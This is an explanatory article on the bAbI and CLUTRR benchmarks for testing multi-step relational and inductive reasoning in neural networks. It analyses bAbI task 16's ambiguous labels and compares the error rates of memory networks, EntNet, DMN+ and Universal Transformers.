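# The bAbI and CLUTRR tasks as tests of multi-step relational and inductive reasoning in neural language models

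## Why researchers test reasoning with artificial stories

bAbI and CLUTRR are two collections of short artificial stories with questions. Researchers use them to find out whether a neural language model, a program that learns to process text by adjusting a large number of numerical weights, can combine separate statements into an answer that none of them gives alone. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, introduced bAbI at Facebook AI Research as a set of twenty tasks, with one kind of question in each. CLUTRR followed four years later from McGill University, the Montreal institute Mila and Facebook AI Research. Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, built it from stories about families, and every question in it concerns the relation between two relatives. Neither test calls for specialist knowledge.

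### Two questions worked through

The sixteenth bAbI task is about colours. In one of its stories, Lily is a swan, Lily is white, Bernhard is green, and Greg is a swan. The question is what colour Greg is. The only clue is that he is a swan. Lily, the only other swan in the story, is white, so Greg is presumably white too, and "white" is counted as correct. The sentence about Bernhard doesn't help because his species is never given. The answer depends on the other three sentences, but they don't guarantee it, since some swans are black and Greg could be one of them.

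In a story that Sinha and colleagues gave as an example to the online workers who wrote CLUTRR's prose, John is the proud father of lovely Sylvia, who has a love-hate relationship with her brother Patrick. To work out how John is related to Patrick, a reader must set aside the descriptive details and combine two facts about Sylvia, that John is her father and Patrick is her brother. CLUTRR's rules give siblings the same parents, so Patrick can't be a half-brother with a different father, and John must be his father too.

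Some terms will be needed throughout. A *story* is the short text that a model reads before it answers, and a *fact* is one piece of information in it, such as Lily's being a swan. In bAbI a *supporting fact* is one that the answer needs; the question about Greg has three. A *relation* is what a fact asserts between two people or things, for instance "father of". CLUTRR's makers measure difficulty by *chain length*, written *k*, the number of stated facts that the answer combines. For John and Patrick *k* is 2. A *composition rule* turns two relations into one:

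grandfather(X, Y) ← father(X, Z), father(Z, Y)

Under this rule, X is the grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is the father of Y. Each use of a rule replaces two links of the chain with one, so reducing a chain of *k* facts to a single link takes *k* − 1 uses. A similar rule, with a mother as the second link, covers another example from Sinha and colleagues, in which Alice is Bob's mother and Jim is Alice's father, so Jim is Bob's grandfather.

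*Deduction* means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the facts and rules are true. The fifteenth bAbI task tests deduction. If sheep are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a sheep, then Gertrude is afraid of wolves. *Induction* means inferring a general rule, or a further case, from examples that do not guarantee it. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, give the example of a bag from which someone has drawn ten red balls. That person may infer that all the balls in the bag are red, and then predict the colour of the next. The prediction is a deduction from the rule, so the two kinds of inference often work together. In the Greg example, the reader induces a rule about swans from one white swan and then deduces Greg's colour from it. A reader who already knows the kinship rules needs only deduction for the John and Patrick example, while a learner that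 starts without them must first induce them from other families.

Those other families make up the *training set*, the examples with answers from which a model learns. The *test set* holds different examples, on which researchers score the model. A *trained model* is one fitted to the test's own training examples before scoring, and all the models in the two original papers were trained this way. A *prompted model* is a general language model that receives the question in its input without this fitting. It may also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer. CLUTRR can also be run with *graph input*, where the model receives the facts as a diagram of people joined by labelled links instead of prose, so it has no text to interpret.

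### Why Weston and colleagues wanted toy tasks

Tests with natural stories already existed in 2015. *MCTest* (Richardson, 2013) contains 500 fictional stories and 2,000 multiple-choice questions, all of which a young child could understand. Weston and colleagues thought such tests promising but found the results hard to interpret. A single question might require a system to work out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference), make a deduction and apply common sense, and a wrong answer does not show which step failed. Right answers were not much more informative, because the best systems relied on hand-written patterns or on statistics from very large bodies of text, and Weston and colleagues doubted that either amounted to understanding.

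The bAbI tasks were modeled on software testing. To find out whether a large program works, a programmer first tests its parts, with one small check for each thing a part should do, so that a failed check helps locate the fault. Each bAbI task was meant to be a "leaf" test of this kind, as independent of the others as possible. Tests of combined skills could come later.

Their own experiments include a case where this paid off. They tried a memory network, a neural network that stores the sentences of a story and looks up the ones it needs. The original version made exactly two look-ups, and on the task whose questions need three supporting facts it scored 20%. With a variable number of look-ups the score rose to 100%. On a natural exam the same defect would have cost a few points here and there, mixed up with every other defect. (The training data for both versions also marked which facts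 were the supporting ones, a form of help that Weston and colleagues themselves considered unrealistic.)

Some researchers also worried that choosing methods by their scores on large natural-text datasets could lead researchers to settle on simple statistical methods and never develop better ones, which look worse at first. Simple methods tend to beat elaborate ones when there is a great deal of natural text. An N-gram model, for example, predicts the next word from counts of short runs of words. It works well relative to its competitors, but nobody thinks it understands the text. Artificial problems had helped before. XOR, in which a network must report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, helped motivate neural networks.

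Weston and colleagues wanted the tasks to test learning, so each training set is supposed to contain all the knowledge its test set requires, and a solution programmed by hand would defeat the purpose. They also released the tasks in Hindi and in a version with the English words shuffled so that humans could not read it. A good general learning method should do about equally well on all three versions, but one that relies on ready-made tools for English probably would not.

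### Why Sinha and colleagues wanted another test

By 2019 scores on natural reading tests had risen a good deal, and researchers' suspicion had shifted to whether models were getting answers right for the wrong reasons. A *shortcut* is a regularity in the data that lets a model answer correctly without making the inference the test was meant to require. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), who preferred natural data, found shortcuts in the questions they made for *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* by blanking out a name or term from news articles. Some of these questions could be answered without reading the article. Given the headline "Could Saccharin help beat X?", a model that has only counted words in the *Daily Mail* will fill in "cancer". They therefore replaced the names in each article with arbitrary markers and constantly reshuffled the markers. Two years later, Kočiský,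 Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, still judged that most questions in existing tests could be answered from superficial cues.

Sinha and colleagues adopted the markers for CLUTRR and also controlled the logic of each story. They pointed to research on *artefacts*, accidental patterns introduced when a dataset is made, and to the success of large models such as BERT, which had learned the statistics of vast amounts of text before being tested. If such models led the rankings, they argued, the tests were probably difficult because of the statistics of language rather than the reasoning. That inference is rather loose, because reading a lot of text might improve reasoning too, but it does establish the need for a test that measures reasoning separately from knowledge of language statistics. They also wanted to measure *systematic generalisation*,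 the ability to solve new combinations of known parts, such as a chain of five facts after practice on chains of two and three.

bAbI was among the models for this design. In an early version of the project, Sinha, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning*, credited it with putting reasoning in a controlled setting, and proposed to add longer chains, more distracting sentences and test questions longer than any in training.

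### Family trees, logic programs and coloured blocks

Long before bAbI and CLUTRR, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) tested a neural network on family relations. Hinton drew up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network received a person and one of twelve relations and had to indicate everyone who fitted. Given Colin and "aunt", for example, it had to indicate Colin's two aunts. The trees yield 104 such facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, with different random starting weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other.

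Four test questions are very few, but the result is interesting because counting which names occur together would have misled the network. In training, the name in each test question had occurred with other names but never with the correct answer, so the network must have used something less superficial. When Hinton examined the network's internal units, he found one that tracked a person's generation and another that tracked the branch of the family, although he had supplied neither piece of information.

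Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, gave the same facts to FOIL, a program that writes explicit logical rules. Over twenty random divisions of the data, FOIL answered 78 of 80 test cases correctly, while the network had answered 7 of 8. These results are too close, and the network's test set too small, to show which method was better at the task. Quinlan valued the family trees mainly as a way to compare neural and symbolic learning, and CLUTRR later served the same purpose.

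FOIL belongs to *inductive logic programming*, the branch of machine learning from which CLUTRR takes its kinship problem. Cropper and Dumančić describe a problem in this field as having background knowledge *B*, positive examples *E*⁺ and negative examples *E*⁻. The program searches for a set of rules *H* such that *B* and *H* together imply as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. In the grandparent exercise, *B* lists who is whose mother or father, *E*⁺ lists some grandparents with their grandchildren, and *H* should be the definition of a grandparent. The exercise is still in use, and *ANDRE* (2026) reports a rule learner that recovers the definition as four rules, one each for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father.

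Hinton's network learned family relationships among a fixed set of 24 people. CLUTRR is harder because a model must extract the facts from prose and cannot rely on what it has learned about particular people, since each story has new characters.

The remaining ancestor, *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), is a test about pictures. The paper compared the question-answering systems of the day to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him. A system asked what covers the ground may reply "snow" because people tend to ask about the ground when there is snow on it. CLEVR's images contain only cubes, spheres and cylinders, which software places at random, and each question comes with a small program, such as "find the red things, find what is left of them, count". Running the program on a description of the scene gives the answer.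 Because the program lists each operation, researchers can sort a model's errors by operation. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) singles out this sort of fine-grained diagnosis in its survey of visual tests.

Johnson and colleagues could also check for shortcuts by testing a model that saw the questions but not the images. On questions about colour, it scored close to 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing among eight colours. They also noted that a system could be given the exact description of a scene in place of the image, which would give it "perfect sight". Similarly, giving a model a graph instead of a story in CLUTRR tests its reasoning without requiring it to read the text.

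### What artificial data buys and costs

Artificial stories are useful because a program generates both the story and the questions, so the right answers are known. Researchers can lengthen the chain of facts or add *noise facts*, which the answer does not need, while leaving everything else unchanged. They can also generate new questions in almost any quantity, which matters when the old ones may be in a model's training data. In practice, researchers did not make full use of this freedom. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) observed that bAbI had largely remained a fixed set of questions despite its creators' intentions, partly because its generating scripts offered no convenient controls for difficulty.

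A drawback of artificial stories is that they describe very small worlds. bAbI uses about 150 words in all, and a typical task has four characters, six locations and three objects. CLUTRR's language is richer because people wrote the pieces of text that make up its stories, but Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they oversimplified kinship and gender to keep the problem tractable. More variety is hard to generate. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020) gives pronouns as an example: natural dialogue is full of them, but artificial datasets use them only in restricted ways, so progress on such datasets may not carry over to practical systems. Earlier work gives this concern some support. Hermann and colleagues agreed that artificial stories are excellent for isolating a single phenomenon, but noted that many earlier projects in computational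 linguistics had failed in the move from synthetic data to real text.

Weston and colleagues called the twenty tasks a prerequisite for full language understanding and reasoning. They wrote that a learner that fails a task will likely fail on some real problems that require the same kind of reasoning, but that one that passes them all is "not necessarily close to full reasoning". *What's my model inside of?* (2024) takes the same view of a later set of synthetic tasks, treating them as "unit-tests" on which a poor result is a warning sign.

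A model can fail an artificial test for reasons other than poor reasoning. The original memory network could not answer bAbI's list questions properly because its standard form produced only one word at a time. This weakness would matter outside the test, but it has little to do with whether the network could find the objects that belonged on the list. A high score can also be misleading, as Johnson and colleagues warned. A system with the rules of the CLEVR world built in by hand might score well on CLEVR but be useless on real photographs, so they wanted researchers to use CLEVR alongside other tests. Weston and colleagues likewise said that a method that works on all twenty bAbI tasks must still prove useful on real data.

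## bAbI task 16: inferring a colour from one example

### The simulated world

Weston and colleagues generated all twenty bAbI tasks with a program that works like an old text adventure game. It simulates a world of people, places and objects, each with properties such as location, size or colour. Characters act at random or by simple rules (a hungry person may go looking for food). They can only take possible actions, so nobody can drop something they aren't holding or walk to a place that doesn't adjoin their current one. A story starts as a list of commands such as "joe go playground" and "joe get football". A small grammar then turns the commands into English and varies the wording a little within bAbI's vocabulary of about 150 words, so "get" may become "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took".

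The program can list the supporting facts along with each answer. The public version of the generator, *bAbI tasks*, does this by tracking what a reader would know after each line and which lines that knowledge came from. According to its documentation, the code is a rewrite and can't reproduce the released questions exactly, although its makers checked that models score about the same on both. The released stories are therefore better evidence of what models were tested on in 2015 than the public code is.

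Most answers are one word long and the rest are short lists, so an answer is either right or wrong. For each task, Weston and colleagues used 1,000 questions for training and another 1,000 for testing, and they counted 95% accuracy as a pass. In a footnote, they call both the pass mark and the number of training questions arbitrary. They also described the tasks as noiseless and thought that anyone able to read the language could potentially score 100%, which is not quite true of task 16.

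### Finding the three facts

The example about Greg the swan is shorter than a real test item. The full task 16 stories that later papers reprint have nine sentences about five animals. Five sentences give the animals' kinds, four give the colours of four of them, and the question asks for the colour of the fifth. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, list four kinds (frogs, lions, swans and rhinos) and four colours (green, white, yellow and grey), so a blind guess is right about a quarter of the time. Memorising a colour for each kind doesn't work, because the colours change from story to story. A lion may be green in one story and white in the next.

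In the short example, a model that looks up one sentence at a time can't follow the order of the story. The question contains only Greg's name, so the model has to start with "Greg is a swan", at the end of the story. "Swan" then leads back to "Lily is a swan", and "Lily" leads to "Lily is white", which contains the answer.

The released data list the supporting facts in the order the inference uses them. In a story reprinted in *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023), the question is about Brian, and the supporting facts are listed as line 9 (Brian is a lion), line 1 (Julius is a lion) and line 8 (Julius is white). The rewritten generator seems to drop this order. Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, print a story from it in which the question is about Lily. The supporting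 facts are listed as line 1 (Brian's colour), line 6 (Brian is a rhino) and line 7 (Lily is a rhino), which reverses the order of the inference. A network trained to retrieve facts in the listed order would have to retrieve Brian's colour before the facts that link him to Lily.

### One inductive step among the look-ups

Task 16 mostly requires looking up facts, which other bAbI tasks also require. The table compares it with tasks 2 and 3, which need two and three chained facts, and with task 15, which tests deduction. All four examples come from released stories.

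| Task | Question | Facts, in the order of the inference | What the reader must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Where is the football? | Mary got the football; Mary went to the garden | Objects move with whoever holds them |
| 3 | Where was the apple before the hallway? | Daniel took the apple; he went to the hallway; he had been in the bedroom | The same |
| 15 | What is Jessica afraid of? | Jessica is a mouse; mice are afraid of cats | Nothing further |
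| 16 | What colour is Brian? | Brian is a lion; Julius is a lion; Julius is white | Brian has the same colour as Julius |

Task 3 needs as many facts as task 16, but its answer is certain. If Daniel had the apple when he moved from the bedroom to the hallway, the apple was in the bedroom before. The answer to task 15 is also certain, because the story contains a general statement about mice and Jessica is a mouse. In task 16, the second look-up finds another individual instead of a rule. Nothing in the story connects one lion's colour with another's, so inferring Brian's colour from Julius's is the inductive step. The three retrievals around it are the same kind as those in task 3.

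Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, wrote both inferences as algebra. They represented each word as a vector (a list of numbers) of length one, and each sentence as the product of two such vectors, which is a matrix. For a story in which Lily is a green lion, multiplying the two sentences gives

(**lion** **lily**ᵀ)(**lily** **green**ᵀ) = **lion** (**lily**ᵀ**lily**) **green**ᵀ = **lion** **green**ᵀ

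Lily drops out because the dot product of a length-one vector with itself is 1. The remaining matrix represents the statement that lions are green, inferred from a single lion. In task 15 the corresponding matrix, **mouse** **cat**ᵀ, is already in the story, and multiplying it by **mouse**ᵀ gives **cat**. Applying a rule and inferring one therefore use the same kind of multiplication here, and the algebra cannot mark an inferred rule as less certain than the result of applying a given one.

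A system can also do without the general statement. Yang and colleagues built one in which a language model translates each sentence into a logical fact and a logic program then works out the answer. Their rule for task 16 amounts to this:

colour(Y, C) ← kind(X, K), colour(X, C), kind(Y, K)

Task 16 can be solved with the rule that an animal has colour C if another animal of the same kind has colour C. This copies the colour directly from one animal to another, with no general rule about a kind of animal such as lions. *Selection-Inference* (2022), which tested a language model that selects facts and then draws a conclusion from them, describes the task as inferring a rule about lions and applying it. Both procedures give the same answers, so we can't tell from a model's score on task 16 which one it uses.

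### The first scores

Weston and colleagues tried several methods, whose scores on the same four tasks were as follows, in per cent.

| Method | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 15 | Task 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-sequence (N-gram) classifier | 2 | 7 | 20 | 43 |
| LSTM | 20 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Structured SVM | 74 | 17 | 96 | 24 |
| Original memory network (two look-ups) | 100 | 20 | 74 | 27 |
| Memory network, variable number of look-ups | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
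| The same, with word sequences and nonlinear matching | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The last version, trained on all twenty tasks at once | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 |

An LSTM is a network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it. The LSTM and the word-sequence classifier learned from questions and answers alone. The structured SVM, a classifier that scores whole combinations of facts, also used hand-designed features and outside software that resolved pronouns and worked out who did what to whom. Its training data marked the supporting facts, as did the training data for the memory networks. None of the methods received these marks during testing.

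With four possible colours, guessing would score about 25%, so 23%, 24% and 27% are all close to chance. The simplest method did best of the first four, at 43%, but it may have needed no inference. Suppose a classifier picked one of the story's four colour sentences at random and named its colour. It would pick the relevant sentence a quarter of the time. If colours were equally common and independent of one another, each of the other sentences would also contain the right colour about a quarter of the time. The expected score would be 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4, or about 44%. These assumptions are rough, and the classifier may have been doing something else, but its score is not evidence that it connected Greg with Lily.

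The original memory network failed for a reason built into its design. It gives every sentence *m* in the story a score *s* for how well it matches the question *q*, and retrieves the best one. It then searches again, using both the question and the first sentence it found:

*o*₁ = the *m* with the highest *s*(*q*, *m*)

*o*₂ = the *m* with the highest *s*(*q*, *o*₁, *m*)

Finally it chooses the answer word that best fits *q*, *o*₁ and *o*₂. For the question about Greg, *o*₁ should be "Greg is a swan" and *o*₂ "Lily is a swan". The network must then answer without having retrieved a sentence that mentions a colour. Only "Lily is a swan" links Lily to swans, so skipping it and going straight from "Greg is a swan" to "Lily is white" wouldn't work reliably either, and more training couldn't have fixed these problems.

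Weston and colleagues' remedy was to let the network decide when to stop. They added a special "stop" entry to the memory, and the network kept retrieving sentences until it chose that entry, up to a limit of ten. The score on task 16 rose from 27% to 100%. The same change also solved task 3, which has no inductive step, so the obstacle in task 16 was probably the length of the search. (Task 15 needs only two look-ups, and the extra ones didn't help there. The network was ignoring word order, so it couldn't distinguish "mice are afraid of cats" from "cats are afraid of mice", and the score rose to 100% once it also took in short sequences of words.)

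The structured SVM could select up to three facts, enough for task 16. Weston and colleagues suspected that it made mistakes because it had so many combinations of facts to rank. Its 17% accuracy on task 3 fits that explanation.

Task 16 was among the easiest of the twenty tasks for the memory network once it had enough look-ups. The version with all the improvements needed only 100 training questions to pass it, and no task needed fewer. Training that version on all twenty tasks together lowered its score on task 16 to 94%, which is one point, or ten of the 1,000 test questions, below the pass mark.

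### Stories with more than one answer

Two animals of the same kind can have different colours in a task 16 story. In the story about Brian and Julius, one rhino is white and another is grey, but this doesn't affect the answer because the question is about a lion. In other stories, the difference does affect the answer. Jahrens and Martinetz (2018), in *Multi-layer Relation Networks*, found that about 6% of the task's questions have several possible answers, and that the answer marked correct isn't always the colour with the most support. They used a larger release with 10,000 training questions per task.

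Lee and colleagues give an example from the released training data. The question is again about Brian, who has three fellow lions this time.

| Animal | Kind | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bernhard | lion (line 1) | green (line 4) |
| Julius | lion (line 2) | yellow (line 9) |
| Lily | lion (line 3) | green (line 5) |
| Brian | lion (line 6) | to be inferred |
| Greg | swan (line 7) | grey (line 8) |

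The marked answer is green, and the supporting facts are that Brian is a lion (line 6), Lily is a lion (line 3) and Lily is green (line 5). Lee and colleagues pointed out that yellow is also defensible, since Julius's colour is the latest evidence about lions. They blamed such ambiguity for their method's errors on this task, about half a per cent of the questions. This error rate doesn't measure how many stories are ambiguous, because a method can still give the marked answer to an ambiguous one.

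The marked answers to the ambiguous questions may be random choices among the animals of the right kind. If so, no model could do very well on those questions. A test of 1,000 questions would include about 60 of them, and a model that missed half would score about 97%. Jahrens and Martinetz's own network, which learned from answers alone, scored 97.4%, and they thought ambiguity was what made task 16 so slow to learn. The program in *Incremental and Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Mutually Distinct Examples* (2018), which learns logical rules, scored lower, with 93.6% on task 16 and 100% on most of the others. Its shortfall of 6.4 points is close to the share of ambiguous questions, so it may have got nearly all of them wrong, but the match could be a coincidence. There are enough ambiguous questions to decide whether a model passes at 95%.

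The memory network's score of 100% means it made at most five errors in 1,000 questions, allowing for rounding. Such a score would be unlikely if the labels were random. Unless the 2015 test set happened to contain few ambiguous stories, the marked answers must follow some pattern that a network can learn.

One can look for the pattern by trying simple rules on published stories. Besides the story about lions there is one from Jahrens and Martinetz, in which Greg is a frog of unknown colour. The other frogs are Julius, who is green, and then Lily and Brian, who are both grey, and the marked answer is grey. Neither story separates every rule from the others, so the last column of the table uses a harder one, made up for the purpose:

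*Lily is a swan. Lily is white. Bernhard is a swan. Bernhard is white. Greg is a swan. Julius is a swan. Julius is yellow. Greg is green. Brian is a swan. What colour is Brian?*

| Rule: copy the colour of ... | Lions (marked answer: green) | Frogs (marked answer: grey) | Made-up swans |
|---|---|---|---|
| the animal of that kind whose colour comes last | yellow | grey | green |
| the majority of that kind | green | grey | white |
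| the first animal of that kind | green | green | white |
| the last other animal introduced as that kind | green | grey | yellow |

The story about lions rules out copying the latest colour, and the one about frogs rules out copying the first animal. The majority rule gives the right answer in both stories, but Jahrens and Martinetz found that it fails elsewhere in the data, which leaves the last rule. That rule also picks the right animal in the story about lions, because Lily is the last lion introduced apart from Brian and the supporting facts are about her.

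Two stories can't establish a rule, but a memory network could easily learn this one. The network has information about the order of the sentences, so at its second look-up it could choose the most recent sentence about another animal of the same kind. It would learn to do this from the marked supporting facts, which identify the animal that the answer depends on in every ambiguous training story. A network trained on answers alone is given only the colour and has to infer which animal it came from.

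Other systems handle the conflict differently. The logical rule that Yang and colleagues wrote doesn't select a single colour, so for the made-up story it would return white, yellow and green. Their system still scored 100% on task 16, so something outside the rule must have resolved the ambiguous cases, either by picking one colour or by accepting any set of answers that included the one marked correct. *Selection-Inference* shows a story with two white rhinos and a green one, and notes that either colour could be the answer. Its system answered green and cited the green rhino as the reason, so a reader can at least see where the answer came from.

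Most people would probably answer white for the made-up story, the colour of two of the four other swans. If the released data follow the last rule, the answer marked correct would be yellow, because Julius is the last of the others introduced as a swan. The scoring would then favour a model that had learned the generator's patterns over one that weighed the evidence sensibly.

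## What passing the bAbI tasks showed

The memory network that passed task 16 in 2015 was trained on data that marked the supporting facts. By the end of 2016, another network had passed all twenty tasks without those marks, although it trained on ten times as many questions. Researchers made this progress by changing how a network searches a story. In that period, several otherwise successful networks couldn't learn task 16.

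### Attention over stored sentences

Weston and colleagues' network retrieved the sentence with the highest score. This retrieval step is hard to learn from answers alone, because a small change to the network's weights usually doesn't change which sentence is chosen, so a wrong answer doesn't indicate which way to adjust the scores. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) replaced the choice with a weighted average over all the sentences, an operation now known as attention.

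Their network turns the question into a vector *u*. It turns each sentence *i* into two vectors, *m*ᵢ for matching and *c*ᵢ for content. One look-up, which they call a hop, works like this:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u* · *m*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u* · *m*ⱼ)

*o* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *c*ᵢ

new *u* = *u* + *o*

The dot product *u* · *m*ᵢ measures how well a sentence matches the question. The exponentials turn these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, a step called a softmax. The output *o* is the weighted average of the sentences' content, and adding it to *u* gives the vector for the next hop. After the last hop, another matrix *W* turns the result into a score for each possible answer word.

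In the story about Greg the swan, the right sentence might score 4 at each hop and the other three 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the right sentence would get a weight of 54.6/57.6, or about 0.95, and the others would get about 0.02 each.

| Sentence | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily is a swan | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Lily is white | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Bernhard is green | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
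| Greg is a swan | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

After the first hop, *u* contains "Greg" from the question and "swan" from the story. Both swan sentences match "swan" at the second hop, so the network must also learn to give a lower score to sentences that mention Greg. The third hop returns a mixture of 0.95 parts white to 0.02 parts green, so the answer is white. Because every step is smooth, if the answer is wrong, calculus gives the effect of each weight on the error through all three hops, and nobody has to mark the supporting facts.

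The weights in the table are invented, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues report real ones for a similar story about frogs. Their trained network put 0.76 of its weight on "Greg is a frog", then 0.98 on "Brian is a frog", then all of it on "Brian is yellow".

Error on task 16 depended as much on how training began as on the number of hops. In networks that learned all twenty tasks together from 1,000 questions each, the error was 47.4% with one hop, 51.3% with two and 3.5% with three. A three-hop network that learned only task 16 had an error of 52.1% with ordinary training. The error fell to 1.6% when Sukhbaatar and colleagues used a "linear start", in which they left the softmax out of the hops until the network stopped improving and then put it back.

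### What later designs changed

*Dynamic memory networks* also pass over the story several times, updating a memory after each pass. The original version read the whole story word by word with a single recurrent network, and it did badly when the supporting facts were not marked. *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering* (Xiong, Merity and Socher, 2016) introduced an improved version, DMN+. It encodes each sentence separately, then lets information flow between sentences in both directions. Its attention takes account of the order of the facts, which a plain weighted average loses, and each pass has its own weights for updating the memory. The average error over the twenty tasks fell from 11.8% to 2.8%, and the error on questions with two supporting facts fell from 36.0% to 0.3%. DMN+ failed only task 16, with an error of 45.3%.

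The *recurrent entity network*, or EntNet, reads the story once, before it sees the question. Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, gave it about twenty memory cells, each with a fixed key *w*ⱼ and a changing content *h*ⱼ. When a sentence *s* arrives, a gate decides how much to rewrite each cell:

*g*ⱼ = σ(*s* · *h*ⱼ + *s* · *w*ⱼ)

The function σ keeps the gate's value between 0 and 1. Suppose one cell has "ball" as its key, and the story says "Mary picked up the ball. Mary went to the garden." The second sentence doesn't mention the ball, but the cell's content now includes Mary, so the gate can open and the network can record that the ball is in the garden. EntNet was the first network to pass all twenty tasks with only the answers as supervision.

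Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, dropped sequential search altogether. Their *relation network* treats each sentence as an object *o*ᵢ and looks at every pair:

answer = *f*( Σᵢⱼ *g*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ, *q*) )

Here *g* and *f* are small networks and *q* is the question. Task 16 needs three facts, but two pairs can cover them. From the pair "Lily is a swan" and "Lily is white", *g* can encode that a swan is white, and from another pair it can encode that Greg is a swan. Then *f* only has to combine the two results. The relation network may or may not have worked this way, but it passed task 16 with an error of 2.1%. It failed the tasks with two and three supporting facts, where the order of events matters and stories can be much longer than the twenty sentences it could take in.

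The last design comes from *Universal Transformers* (2018). A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, uses attention to update each word's vector based on the other words, in a fixed number of layers. The universal version applies one layer repeatedly and can vary the number of repetitions from word to word. It passed all twenty tasks, whether each task had its own network or one network learned them all.

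### Why task 16 stayed unsolved

The table gives the percentage error on task 16 and the number of tasks passed. Single-task training uses a separate network for each task, while joint training uses one network for all twenty. The best run is the one that did best overall on training or held-out questions, so it can be worse than average on a particular task. The DNC, or differentiable neural computer, is a DeepMind network that learns to write to and read from an external memory.

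| Network | Questions per task | Training | Task 16, best run | Task 16, average run | Tasks passed, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end memory network | 1,000 | single | 52.1 | – | 7 |
| The same, linear start | 1,000 | single | 1.6 | – | 8 |
| The same, linear start | 1,000 | joint | 3.5 | – | 9 |
| The same, hops share weights | 1,000 | joint | 51.0 | – | 10 |
| EntNet | 1,000 | single | 53.2 | – | 5 |
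| Universal Transformer | 1,000 | single | 5.8 | 9.1 | 17 |
| Universal Transformer | 1,000 | joint | 15.4 | 34.1 | 15 |
| End-to-end memory network, linear start | 10,000 | single | 0.1 | – | 16 |
| Larger version, hops share weights | 10,000 | single | 51.8 | – | 17 |
| DMN+ | 10,000 | single | 45.3 | – | 19 |
| DNC | 10,000 | joint | 55.1 | 53.6 | 18 |
| EntNet | 10,000 | single | 0.2 | – | 20 |
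| EntNet | 10,000 | joint | 52.1 | 53.3 | 16 |
| Relation network (one run) | 10,000 | joint | 2.1 | – | 18 |
| Universal Transformer | 10,000 | single | 0.4 | 1.9 | 20 |
| Universal Transformer | 10,000 | joint | 1.2 | 0.9 | 20 |

With 10,000 questions, every error rate in the table is either below 3% or between 45% and 56%. Even the higher rates are well below the 75% expected from guessing randomly among four colours, so the networks that failed had learned something.

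They may have learned to guess from the four animals whose colours the story gives. Naming one of the four colours at random would give an error of about 56%, as calculated in the previous section. If colours are independent and equally likely, the most common colour belongs to 2.125 of the four animals on average, so naming that colour would be right 53% of the time, an error of 47%. The failing networks' error rates were between these two figures or close to them. The one-hop memory network fits the second strategy especially well, with errors of 47.4% after 1,000 questions per task and 47.3% after 10,000. With a single hop it can't follow the chain from Greg to Lily to white, but its weighted average over the colour sentences will favour the colour that occurs most.

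Getting beyond the guess is difficult because a network gains little from learning only part of the chain. Finding "Greg is a swan" doesn't improve the answer until the network can also find the other swan and then that swan's colour. Training works by small improvements, so a network can easily get stuck on the guess. This would also explain why results vary so sharply between runs of the same design. *Metalearned Neural Memory* (2019) reports twelve runs of its best network, with an error on task 16 of 1% or less in eleven runs and 49.2% in the other.

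Small design changes can decide which of the two happens. Xiong and colleagues noticed that the end-to-end memory network nearly solved task 16 when it added *o* to *u*, but not when a more complex, nonlinear step updated the memory. They suggested that the complex update stops training from converging on some simpler tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of Sukhbaatar and colleagues' networks failed without the nonlinear step. This network used the same word vectors at every hop, with a learned linear adjustment of *u*, and had an error of 51.0%, compared with 3.5% for the version whose vectors differed between hops. Perhaps sharing vectors made it harder to search by name, then by kind, then by name again. Henaff and colleagues found a similar effect in a simplified EntNet that ignored word order. It made no errors on task 16 when it learned its own keys, but had an error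 of 46.5% when the researchers tied the keys to particular words.

Joint training has no consistent effect on task 16 either. EntNet passed the task when trained on it alone and failed it when trained on all twenty tasks jointly. The network in *Universal Recurrent Event Memories for Streaming Data* (2023) did the reverse, with an error of 48.5% when trained on the task alone and 0.6% when trained jointly. The problem also persisted over time. *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* describes a network that passed the other nineteen tasks in each of ten joint runs but failed task 16 in all ten, with an average error of 47.9%. Better overall performance doesn't necessarily help. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers* (2019) cut the DNC's average error from 16.9% to as little as 9.5%, but every variant's error on task 16 stayed between 53% and 55%.

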